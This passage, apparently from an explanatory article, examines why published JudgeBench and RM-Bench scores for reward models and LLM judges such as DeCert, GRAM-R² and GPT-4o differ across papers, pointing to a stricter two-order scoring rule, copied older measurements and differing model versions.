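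DeCert's requirement that a judge be correct in both orders explains part of the difference on JudgeBench, but probably not all. A judge that is right 81% of the time in each order is wrong 19% of the time in each, so it can fail the stricter test on at most 38% of comparisons and would score at least 62%. The requirement also doesn't apply to the RM-Bench scores in these tables, which still differ by 16 points for GRAM-R² and 11 for RewardAnything-8B. Model versions, prompts or settings may explain the rest. Li and colleagues report 64.2% on RM-Bench for a 3-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R².

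GPT-4o's scores are identical because Sun and colleagues copied them from RationaleRM's table, which took them from earlier work. The team ran GRAM-R² and RewardAnything-8B themselves, so DeCert's table mixes old and new measurements. The order of its rows therefore can't establish whether GPT-4o is a better judge than GRAM-R². The comparison between DeCert and outcome-only training is much more reliable, because the same researchers ran both from the same starting models and source data.
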